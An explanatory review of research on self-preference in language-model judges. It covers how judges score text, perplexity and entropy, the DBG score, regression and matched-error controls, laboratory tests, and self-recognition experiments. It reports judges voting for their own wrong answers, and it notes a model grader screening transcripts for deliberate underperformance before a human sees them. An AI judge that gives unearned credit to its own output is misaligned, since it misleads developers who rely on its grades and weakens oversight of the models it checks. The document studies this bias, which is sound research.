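# Self-preference in language model judges and the familiarity of a model's own text

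## What does it mean for a language model to prefer its own text?

Self-preference is a language model's tendency to rate its own text above text from other sources by more than the difference in quality warrants. It matters because language models now do much of the grading of other language models. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (for "large language model"). *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes this practice as the dominant way of evaluating language models and points to hundreds of documented deployments in industry.

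Judges also shape the models they grade. A judge's score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) covers this use and two others that come after training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers and the judge picks one to keep. In judge-guided revision, the model rewrites an answer based on the judge's verdict. When the judge and writer are the same model, any bias directly affects the result. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn of a feedback loop in which models improve by their own judgment but not at the task.

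A judge might favour its own text because it recognises the text, because it can predict the text easily, or because the prompt says the judge wrote it. Easy prediction might also make a model's own mistakes look plausible to it. The effect would then somewhat resemble anosognosia, in which a patient is unaware of a deficit such as paralysis after a stroke. Separating these possibilities requires a rough understanding of how a language model produces a verdict.

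### Tokens and probabilities

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the token after that. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A model of this kind writes all its text by repeating these steps.

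Training a language model to predict the next word produces a base model. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The assistant's input is a chat record divided into user turns, which contain what the person typed, and assistant turns, which contain the model's own replies.

A language model can make a choice by predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model whose input ends "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". The choice is whichever of "positive" and "negative" is more probable as the next token. A judge works the same way, except that the question is about the quality of a text.

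### How a model acts as a judge

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Comparing every pair among 15 models this way takes 105 judgments per question. Direct scoring takes only 15, because the judge sees one text at a time and gives it a number, say from 1 to 5. However, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which set the pattern for much later work, notes that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

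Either format can include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, each in two orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It did so in 3 of 20 when the prompt also contained a solution it had worked out beforehand, without seeing the answers under review. A judge can evidently be misled by a wrong solution to a problem it is able to solve.

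The newer format is the rubric, a list of separate criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with ordinary judging, in which the criteria are usually implicit. Some rubrics require little subjective judgment. IFEval, an instruction-following test that Pombal and colleagues used, has criteria such as "no commas", which a short program can check. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has 48,562 criteria across 5,000 cases, and many of them concern more subjective qualities such as tone.

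A verdict of "A" alone doesn't show how close the call was, so Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, read the probabilities behind it. Suppose a judge compares its own summary of a news article, as option A, with another model's summary, as option B. Its next-token probabilities are 0.60 for "A" and 0.20 for "B", with the rest on irrelevant tokens. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to one puts the judge's confidence in its own summary at 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Token probabilities can also make a score more precise. If they are 0.1 for "3", 0.6 for "4" and 0.3 for "5", the weighted average is 4.2, whereas the most likely token alone would give 4.

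The 0.75 may reflect a preference for place A rather than for the summary, so the experimenter swaps the two texts and asks again. Suppose the probabilities are now 0.45 for "A" and 0.30 for "B". The judge's own summary is now in place B, so the confidence in it is 0.30/(0.45 + 0.30), or 0.40. The average over both orders is 0.575, a much weaker preference than the original 0.75 suggested.

This correction matters because swapping the texts reversed the verdict in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2 in experiments by Panickssery and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which an answer wins only if the judge picks it in both orders and anything else is a tie. Averaging keeps weak preferences that the stricter rule discards, which is one reason two studies of the same judge can report different amounts of self-preference.

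Comparisons by newer judges still need to be run in both orders. Norman and colleagues tested 21 of these judges and measured how far the share of wins for position A was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and was 0.083 for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost perfectly consistent across runs, yet both favoured one position by more than 0.10.

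A judge's position bias also depends on the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 in that test, which used the chat questions of MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the same judge strongly favored the second text when comparing summaries. Of the 908 comparisons the paper classed as biased, the judge chose the second text in both orders 794 times and the first text once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral on summaries. A single correction factor is therefore not enough for a judge, and a study that always puts the judge's own text in the same position cannot separate self-preference from position bias.

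### Perplexity, entropy and on-policy text

The idea that a judge favours what it finds easy to predict needs a measure of ease. The usual one is perplexity, which Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page from the model-hosting company, defines as the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | what precedes it))

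N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 to the three tokens of a text. Their product is 0.1, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.1, or about 2.15. If the probabilities were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the product would be 0.001 and the perplexity 10. Each token would then be, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among ten equally likely tokens. A text with low perplexity is easy for the model to predict and in that sense familiar, even if the model has never processed it before. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same paragraph can have a low perplexity for one judge and a high one for another.

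Output entropy is a related quantity that researchers sometimes use in its place. It measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, before anyone knows which token comes:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is about 0.69 nats; if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 0.06. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one token, its entropy is low, but perplexity still rises if the text contains a different token.

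Both measures tend to depend on where the text came from. Text is on-policy if the model reading it also generated it, and off-policy if it came from any other source. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a system's rule for choosing its actions. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, at each token of its own chat replies and of ordinary web pages. The median was 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on the web pages. An entropy of 1.74 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about six tokens, while 0.02 nats means that one token has nearly all the probability.

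Part of that gap arises because web pages differ from chat replies in subject and style, and because the web text had no chat formatting around it. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore also gave five assistant models their own and each other's replies to the same 20 prompts. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own replies, although the gaps were far smaller. Those replies were in the assistant turn. A judge is more often given its own text quoted in a user turn, next to another model's, and the text is still on-policy there.

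### Self-preference and self-recognition

Panickssery and colleagues use "self-preference" and "self-recognition" in a plain sense, which is the useful one. Self-preference is a pattern in a judge's scores. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell text it generated from text by other models or by people, and we measure it by how often the model is right. Neither requires the model to have any concept of itself, and Panickssery and colleagues explicitly set aside the suggestion of a self in words like "prefer" and "recognise".

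Under these definitions, self-preference and self-recognition can each exist without the other. A model might learn in training both to write neat numbered lists and to give them high marks. It would then rate its own answers highly, along with anyone else's lists, even if it performed at chance when asked which answer it wrote. Another model might reliably recognise its own text from a stock phrase and still grade that text exactly as a careful human would. Whether the two occur together in practice, and whether one causes the other, are empirical questions. Panickssery and colleagues studied them by training models to recognise their own text better.

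Self-preference is harder to show than self-recognition, because a judge may give its own text a high mark without being biased towards itself. The text may be good, or the judge may be lenient with everybody. To account for leniency, Pombal and colleagues compare how much a judge overrates its own text with how much it overrates text from unrelated models. Ruling out either explanation requires a gold judgment, which is an outside standard of quality such as human votes, a checkable answer or a panel of uninvolved models. Much of the disagreement about self-preference concerns how good that standard is.

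### The first reports

Three papers from 2023 brought the bias to general notice, and none of them had a gold judgment strong enough to settle the matter.

Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology. They had six models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, then compared the win rates given by model judges with those given by human voters, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, which fits poorly with a bias towards the self. Zheng and colleagues concluded that, with so little data and such small differences, they could not determine whether the bias existed, but later papers often cite the percentages without this caveat. They added that a better experiment would be difficult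 because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, called the same tendency "egocentric bias" and tested 16 models for it using 50 questions. When labels like "System Star" replaced the models' names, GPT-4 chose its own answer at a rate of 0.78, compared with 0.24 for random choice. When the real names were shown, the rate fell to 0.06. GPT-4's choices also became far more dependent on the answers' position, which Koo and colleagues suggest as the reason for the drop. The rate for Koala, a smaller model, rose from 0.48 to 0.86 when the names were shown.

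The 0.78 has its own weakness, because GPT-4 was probably the best writer of the 16 models. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that some models' answers may simply be better. They tried to rule this out with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, on which all the models scored about the same. But a measure that barely separates GPT-4 from models with seven billion parameters seems too insensitive to rule out a difference in quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, later found that many of the examples in earlier findings did not hold up against a stricter baseline.

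The label "narcissistic" comes from *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023), which studied an older kind of judge. Its 20 evaluators were built on models such as BART, T5 and GPT-2. Each scored a summary by adding up the log-probabilities its model gave to the summary's tokens, with the source article or a human-written summary as context, rather than by answering a question about quality. Evaluators tended to score summaries from their own underlying model highest, especially when size and training data matched too. The effect was stronger when the evaluator had only the article as context. Human ratings covered only a few of the models that wrote the summaries, on about 100 articles, which is too little data for firm conclusions about how far the scores departed from quality.

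If the weights are equal and average over the tokens, such a score is exactly minus the logarithm of perplexity. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so a score made of those probabilities tends to be high for its own writing, whatever the quality. Liu and colleagues therefore found a preference for familiar text using a score that itself measures familiarity. A present-day judge returns a verdict instead of the probability of the text, and that verdict is not mathematically tied to perplexity.

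## How much self-preference remains once quality and difficulty are controlled?

A judge that picks its own answer in 80% of comparisons may be fair if its answers are better 80% of the time. A raw gap between the scores a judge gives its own text and other text is therefore weak evidence of bias, especially for the strongest models, whose answers are better most often.

Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure how much a judge favors its own answers beyond what their quality justifies. They estimate quality in different ways, and the self-preference that remains ranges from less than zero to more than 20 percentage points.

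### Comparing the judge with uninvolved models

In *Beyond the Surface*, Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) paired models and had each judge its own answers against the other's. Three uninvolved models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) judged the same comparisons, and their majority vote served as the gold judgment. The DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgment gives them.

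The reasoning behind the score treats a judge's opinion of a text as the text's true quality plus a bias. Let δ be the amount by which the judge's own answer is better than the other answer, and b the extra credit the judge gives its own. The chance that the judge picks its own answer is then σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. For an unbiased judge the chance is σ(δ), so:

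DBG score = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

If the two answers are equally good and b is 0.5, the judge picks its own answer 62% of the time instead of 50%, which gives a DBG score of 12 points. If δ is 3, the same bias raises the figure only from 95% to 97%. DBG scores from even and lopsided matches are therefore not directly comparable.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen 50.0%. Qwen's gold win rate was 54.5%, so it underrated itself, even though comparing only the two judges would suggest mild self-preference.

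Small models had far larger DBG scores than large ones. Against the same Llama opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 2.1. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are fairer judges. They also found that post-training does not always make the bias worse: the base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 points in one pairing, and its post-trained version scored 0.2. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also showed the bias. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 4.8, compared with 2.6 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model.

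These small scores are hard to interpret because the gold judgment also has errors. In a check on 100 comparisons between two Llama models, the gold panel and human annotators agreed on 74. If they had judged independently with the same overall win rates, they would have agreed on about 54. The panel gave the larger Llama a win rate of 66% and the humans gave it 63%, a difference as big as several of the DBG scores for large models. A score of two or three points is therefore not good evidence of self-preference.

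A score of 41.7 is too large to attribute to the panel, but it may not be self-preference either. A model with half a billion parameters rarely writes a better answer than one with 70 billion. If it also can't tell which answer is better and picks at random, it will choose its own answer about half the time, far more often than that answer is better. Its DBG score will then be very large even though it doesn't prefer its own text.

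### Counting votes for wrong answers

Questions with checkable answers remove the need for a panel. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used 500 mathematics problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and the programming tasks of MBPP+, which can be checked by running the code. Each of eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, with each pair shown in both orders.

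Much of the self-preference was justified because the preferred answer was correct. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.80 on mathematics, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on code. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for itself on mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, its own answer was the right one 97% of the time.

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues define harmful self-preference as the share of votes a judge gives its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right. For Qwen2.5-72B, this share was 86% on mathematics, 74% on MMLU and 63% on code. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong they tended to vote for their own answer more often, most clearly on mathematics and MMLU.

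The 86% is less reliable than it seems because it weights all seven opponents equally. Qwen2.5-72B's rate was 100% against five of them, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. The five were weaker models such as Llama-3.2-1B, which seldom solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so each 100% must come from a handful of cases. The trend with model size also has exceptions. On mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B's rate was 34%, barely above Llama-3.2-3B's 33%.

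A deeper difficulty is that a judge's wrong answers occur on exactly the questions it is worst at grading. A student who believes the answer is C will mark C as correct no matter who wrote it. Before we call a judge's vote for its own wrong answer self-preference, we need to know how the same judge treats someone else's wrong answer.

### A regression with other models as the comparison

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, supply a comparison of this kind for ordinary ratings. They ask whether a judge gives its own text a higher score than it gives other models' text that humans rated equally good. The method is a linear regression, which in words is:

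judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + β × human score + γ × (1 if the text is the judge's own) + λ × (1 if another model of its family wrote it) + adjustment for the quality under review + error

The coefficient β measures how closely the judge follows the human raters, and γ measures self-preference. λ measures family preference, the extra support the judge gives to text by other models in its family. In an example from Spiliopoulou and colleagues, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If the human raters give two texts 0.5 each, this judge gives another model's text 0.40 and its own 0.65.

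The statistical model was fitted to 5,364 responses that nine language models wrote to 596 prompts. Three trained people rated each response on qualities such as helpfulness and factual correctness, and the nine models then rated all the responses. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own text. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own text, mostly when judging whether it was faithful to the source. GPT and Claude judges also overrated text from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

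The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also differed by roughly 0.02, so a bias of that size could decide which ranks higher. The pattern persisted when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length, used other statistical models, dropped the two weakest writers, or replaced the human ratings with those of models from other families.

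Noise in the human ratings could still produce some of this bias. The raters' agreement averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Alpha can be low despite such frequent agreement because most of the ratings were high, which makes matches by chance likely. Noisy ratings make a regression underestimate β, the effect of quality on the judge's score. Suppose a judge's text is better by 0.2 and the judge scores it accurately, but noise halves the estimate of β from 1 to 0.5. The regression then attributes only 0.1 of the gap to quality and the other 0.1 to self-preference. This error inflates the apparent bias of models that write well, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the stronger models in the study.

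The regression also mixes questions that the judge can answer with questions that it can't. Roytburg and colleagues separated the two.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg and colleagues start from the same subtraction as the DBG score, the judge's verdict minus the gold judgment, and split it in two:

Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is actually better. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better. ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its own answer is worse. The first half of the formula measures how often the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and the second half measures how often it rejects its own answer when it is better.

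Suppose a judge has the better answer in 70 of 100 comparisons. It picks its own answer with probability 0.9 in those 70 and with probability 0.6 in the other 30. The unearned credit is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the unrecognised merit is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The bias is the difference, 0.11. This equals the judge's overall probability of picking its own answer, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, minus the 0.70 of comparisons in which its answer is better.

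The two halves can cancel. If this judge recognised its better answers only 74% of the time, its bias would be about zero, yet it would still choose its own worse answer 60% of the time. So a judge can score near zero on DBG and still give itself a good deal of unearned credit.

Under this formula, a judge that chooses at random can also have a nonzero bias, even though its choices don't depend on who wrote the text. Its LSP and ILSP are both 0.5. If its own text deserves to win only 10% of comparisons, its bias is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.40. If its text deserves to win 90%, its bias is −0.40.

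### The matched-error control

Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on ILSP and ask how much of it is specific to the judge's own text. They take each question on which the judge's answer lost to some reference answer, and look for other models whose answers to that question also lost to the reference. They then show the judge the same question and the same reference answer, but with another model's losing answer in place of its own. This is the matched-error control. The difference between the two results is the surplus:

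surplus = average of [P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)]

If several substitutes are available for a question, the second probability is an average over them. Each comparison runs in both orders.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen groups. The table gives some of the results. On MMLU and MATH500, a losing answer is a wrong one; on AlpacaEval and XSUM (a set of news articles to summarise), it is one that the gold judgment ranked lower. The rates for other models' answers follow from the other two columns by subtraction.

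| Judge | Test | Losing answers | Picks its own | Picks another model's | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 210 | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 50 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
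| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 1,476 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 104 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B votes for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time. It would vote for another model's wrong answer to the same question 42.7% of the time, so the surplus specific to its own text is only 19.3 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B accepted other models' mistakes more often than its own.

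The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B confirm the suspicion about its DBG score. As a judge, it picked its own losing answers 49.8% of the time and other models' losing answers 50.0% of the time, about what random choice would produce. Its apparent self-preference of 41.7 points came from writing poor answers and judging at random.

The control reverses the earlier conclusion about size. In the AlpacaEval comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the DBG score fell from 41.7 to 2.1 between the 0.5B and the 14B Qwen model, while the surplus rose from −0.2 to 9.2 points, and to 11.9 at 32B. On MMLU, the surplus of the five Qwen models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B. The DBG score can fall while the surplus rises because a large model judges well overall and has few losing answers, so its total bias is small, but it favours itself on those few answers more than a small model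 does.

GPT-4's −22.8 calls for more caution because its substitutes came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4. A summary by one of these models may lose to the reference and still be better than GPT-4's losing summary. In that case, GPT-4 was right to prefer the substitute. This row therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 favours its own summaries.

### What the headline percentages count

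Roytburg and colleagues sum up their results in three percentages that are easy to misread. The best known is that poor judging, rather than self-preference, accounts for 89.6% of the measured effect. To get this figure, they divide each judge's support for other models' losing answers on a test by its support for its own losing answers. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, this ratio is 42.7/62.0, or 69%. For Llama-3.2-3B it is 167%, because that judge supported other models' losing answers more than its own. The full results have 54 combinations of judge and test, and 89.6% is the plain average over the 50 that do not involve news summaries. The average over all 54 would be about 93.5%.

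This kind of average gives a combination with 20 losing answers the same weight as one with 2,341, and values above 100% offset values well below it. The 10.4% that supposedly survives is just 100% minus 89.6%. It doesn't measure the share of judges that are biased or the chance that a given verdict is biased.

According to the paper's abstract, 51% of examples in earlier findings remain statistically significant. Each example is a combination of a judge and a test, and 28 of the 54 combinations (52%) have a surplus significantly above zero at the 5% level. Another 21 have a surplus of zero or less, and five have a positive surplus that could be due to chance. If no judge favoured its own text, two or three of the 54 would probably reach significance by chance, so 28 is good evidence that some self-preference is real. In those 28, judges still gave other models' mistakes about three quarters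 as much support as their own.

### How much weight the control can bear

A substitute answer that is also wrong may differ from the judge's own wrong answer. Suppose a judge chose C on a multiple-choice question, the right answer is A, and the substitute argues for B. The judge may prefer its own text only because it believes C, and might prefer any other text that argued for C just as strongly. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, MMLU and code, the surplus was 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. For the other eight judges it was below zero, in some cases only slightly.

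This is the most informative result in the paper, because the comparison holds both the question and the mistake constant. Something about the text, such as its wording or line of argument, made three large models favour their own version of an error. The result does not show whether the models recognised the text as their own or just found it easier to predict.

The interpretation of the rest is less certain. Roytburg and colleagues attribute it mainly to uncertainty, with judges voting more or less at random on questions they cannot answer. They support this with the entropy of the votes, which is highest when the judge is split evenly between the two answers. The entropy was similar whether the judge was considering its own losing answers or other models', with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. But entropy doesn't show which answer the judge favors, so a judge that picks its own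 answer with probability 0.7, and another model's answer in its place with probability 0.3, has the same entropy in both cases.

Some of the votes were confident. When Mistral-7B had the right answer to a mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer with an average probability of 99.6%, and other models' wrong answers with an average probability of about 95%. There were probably very few such problems, but the judge confidently rejected Mistral's correct answers whoever wrote the alternative. This is as harmful as self-preference for someone who needs accurate grades, although the remedy may be different.

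The choice of substitutes seems to matter less. Leaving out models from the judge's own family made little difference. The judges and their substitutes had similar overall win rates, with a correlation of 0.85, so the substitutes were not generally much stronger or weaker than the judge. However, the GPT-4 comparison shows that individual judges can still be poorly matched.

The gold standard for open-ended tasks is a larger weakness. Roytburg and colleagues reused the three-model panel from the DBG study for AlpacaEval, truthfulness and translation. Pairs of its members agreed with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some answers labeled as losing were probably better, and a judge that picked them was correct. GPT-5 supplied the labels for the news summaries. The results for mathematics, code and multiple choice don't have this problem, and a significant surplus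 remained in 16 of those 33 combinations.

Self-preference is also harder to measure in strong models because they make so few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B's surplus of 20.0 points on MATH500 is based on 20 wrong answers. It is significantly above zero, but the p-value implies a margin of error of about ten points either way. The surplus also varied between 4.9 and 38.8 points depending on whose correct answer was the alternative. Researchers would need harder questions to apply the method to current systems.

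The control also changes what we can conclude about having judges reason before a verdict. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when the judge first wrote out its reasoning, for example from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. That could mean less favouritism or simply better grading. Roytburg and colleagues applied the control and found that reasoning had an inconsistent effect. With reasoning, the surplus rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics but fell from 23.3 to 9.7 for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU. Still, the surplus in their tables was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 cases, including all five on MMLU. The comparison is rough because the number of losing answers differs greatly between the two sets of results.

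### Newer models and the laboratories' own tests

The judges in these controlled studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Most date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest in the matched-error study, Llama 4 Scout, came out in 2025. More recent models have been tested, but mostly for a different effect, where a judge gives a text a better mark when a label attributes it to that judge or its family.

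*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that automatically generates tests of model behaviour. One of its four published benchmarks measures "self-preferential bias" in 16 models. In a typical scenario, the model sees several abstracts for a research paper, all about equally good, and is told that it wrote one of them. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, devises the scenarios and rates each response from 1 to 10 for self-preference. The score is the share of responses rated 7 or higher.

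Among four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preference score, which matches an earlier test in Anthropic's system card for that model (a system card is the report a laboratory publishes about a new model). The order of the other three depended on how much reasoning Opus 4.1 did as evaluator. More reasoning by the model under test also lowered the score. Claude Sonnet 4 more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, but it did not choose more evenly among the options.

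Bloom's score is hard to compare with a surplus or a DBG score because it doesn't subtract the choices a neutral model would make by chance. Given four equally good abstracts, such a model would pick the one with its own label a quarter of the time. The system card for Sonnet 4.5 used a cleaner measure, the change in how often a model picks an option once a label ties that option to the model. Neither test requires the model to have written the text, so both measure the effect of attribution, meaning what the judge learns or assumes about who wrote it.

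Anthropic's later test also disclosed the supposed author, to check whether Claude models rate transcripts more favourably when told that Claude wrote them. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the bias was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. The two least biased models are also the most capable of the four, the opposite of the size trend in the matched-error results. Both results can hold because a model could learn to ignore a label and still favour its own unlabelled text.

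Tests from outside the laboratories also report little or no effect. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 to rate plans for defending computer networks. The same four models had written the plans, but Malacaria and Zhang rotated the names so that, for example, Claude saw ChatGPT's plan labelled as Claude's. They then compared each rating with the one the same judge gave the plan when it had no name on it. On a six-point scale, seeing its own name changed the judge's rating by +0.33 for ChatGPT, +0.11 for Claude, −0.26 for Gemini and −0.19 for Grok. The average change across the four judges was zero, and so was the median change for each judge.

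Labels could sway these judges. When Malacaria and Zhang called a deliberately poor plan the "optimal defender", its rating rose by 1.68 points, so a general indifference to labels does not explain the null result for the judges' own names. But each judge supplied only 27 pairs of ratings, and the anonymous round had eight plans, some of them deliberately weak, while the round with names had four. Because the prompt asked for comparative ratings, the different set of plans may account for shifts of a few tenths of a point.

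Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested coding agents, models that write and edit software with tools. As reviewers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate code from their own company's models more favourably. This is evidence against family preference in one common use, though code review lets a judge look for definite faults.

None of these newer tests compares a judge's own unlabelled mistake with another model's mistake on the same question, so they leave open whether the surplus found in Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B persists in current models. This matters in practice because the laboratories use their own models to check their own models. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals and signs of deliberate underperformance. A researcher reviewed only the twenty transcripts or segments that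 the grader scored above a set threshold, so if the grader was too lenient with a transcript, no person would have looked at it.

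## Can a model tell which text it wrote?

Three large judges in the matched-error study favoured their own version of a mistake over another model's version of the same mistake. They may have recognised their own text, either explicitly or implicitly. Explicit recognition means that a model answers correctly when asked whether it wrote a text. Implicit recognition means that it computes different probabilities while reading its own text than while reading someone else's, without being able to report any difference. A model could have either ability alone.

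Tests of whether a model can explicitly identify its own text seem to contradict each other. Panickssery and colleagues reported 73.5% accuracy for GPT-4 on summaries, while several later studies found little or no recognition. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how many texts the model saw, who wrote the other texts and what the model was asked.

### Choosing between texts

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, borrowed the idea of security questions, which a bank might use to confirm a customer's identity. Each of ten models wrote questions meant to help it recognise its own answers later. All ten answered the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers then showed each model a question with two, three or five answers and asked which one it had written.

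When asked which answer it had written, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that could not tell the two apart would choose its own about half the time, so GPT-3.5 could distinguish them but tended to choose the wrong one. The ten models largely agreed on whose answers to claim as their own, and ranking the models by how often their answers were claimed gave an order similar to a public ranking of ability, with GPT-4 as the clear exception. The pattern hardly changed when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred. They concluded that the models were picking whichever answer seemed best rather than recognizing their own.

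A strong model that claims whichever text it rates higher as its own will often be right by accident. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, call this rule a quality heuristic. They tested for it in 21 models by comparing recognition with each model's Elo rating, which summarises how often human voters prefer its answers. Accuracy approached 100% against much weaker writers and fell below chance against stronger ones. In pairwise tests, how often a model rated its own text higher accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the type of text.

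Quality may not fully explain the results. Against an equally rated writer, the fitted accuracy was above 50% for 21 of 23 evaluators (some models count twice, with and without reasoning), and for 17 of them the whole confidence interval was above 50%. This could be real recognition or self-preference, because a model that prefers its own style and identifies whichever text it prefers as its own would beat chance without recognising anything.

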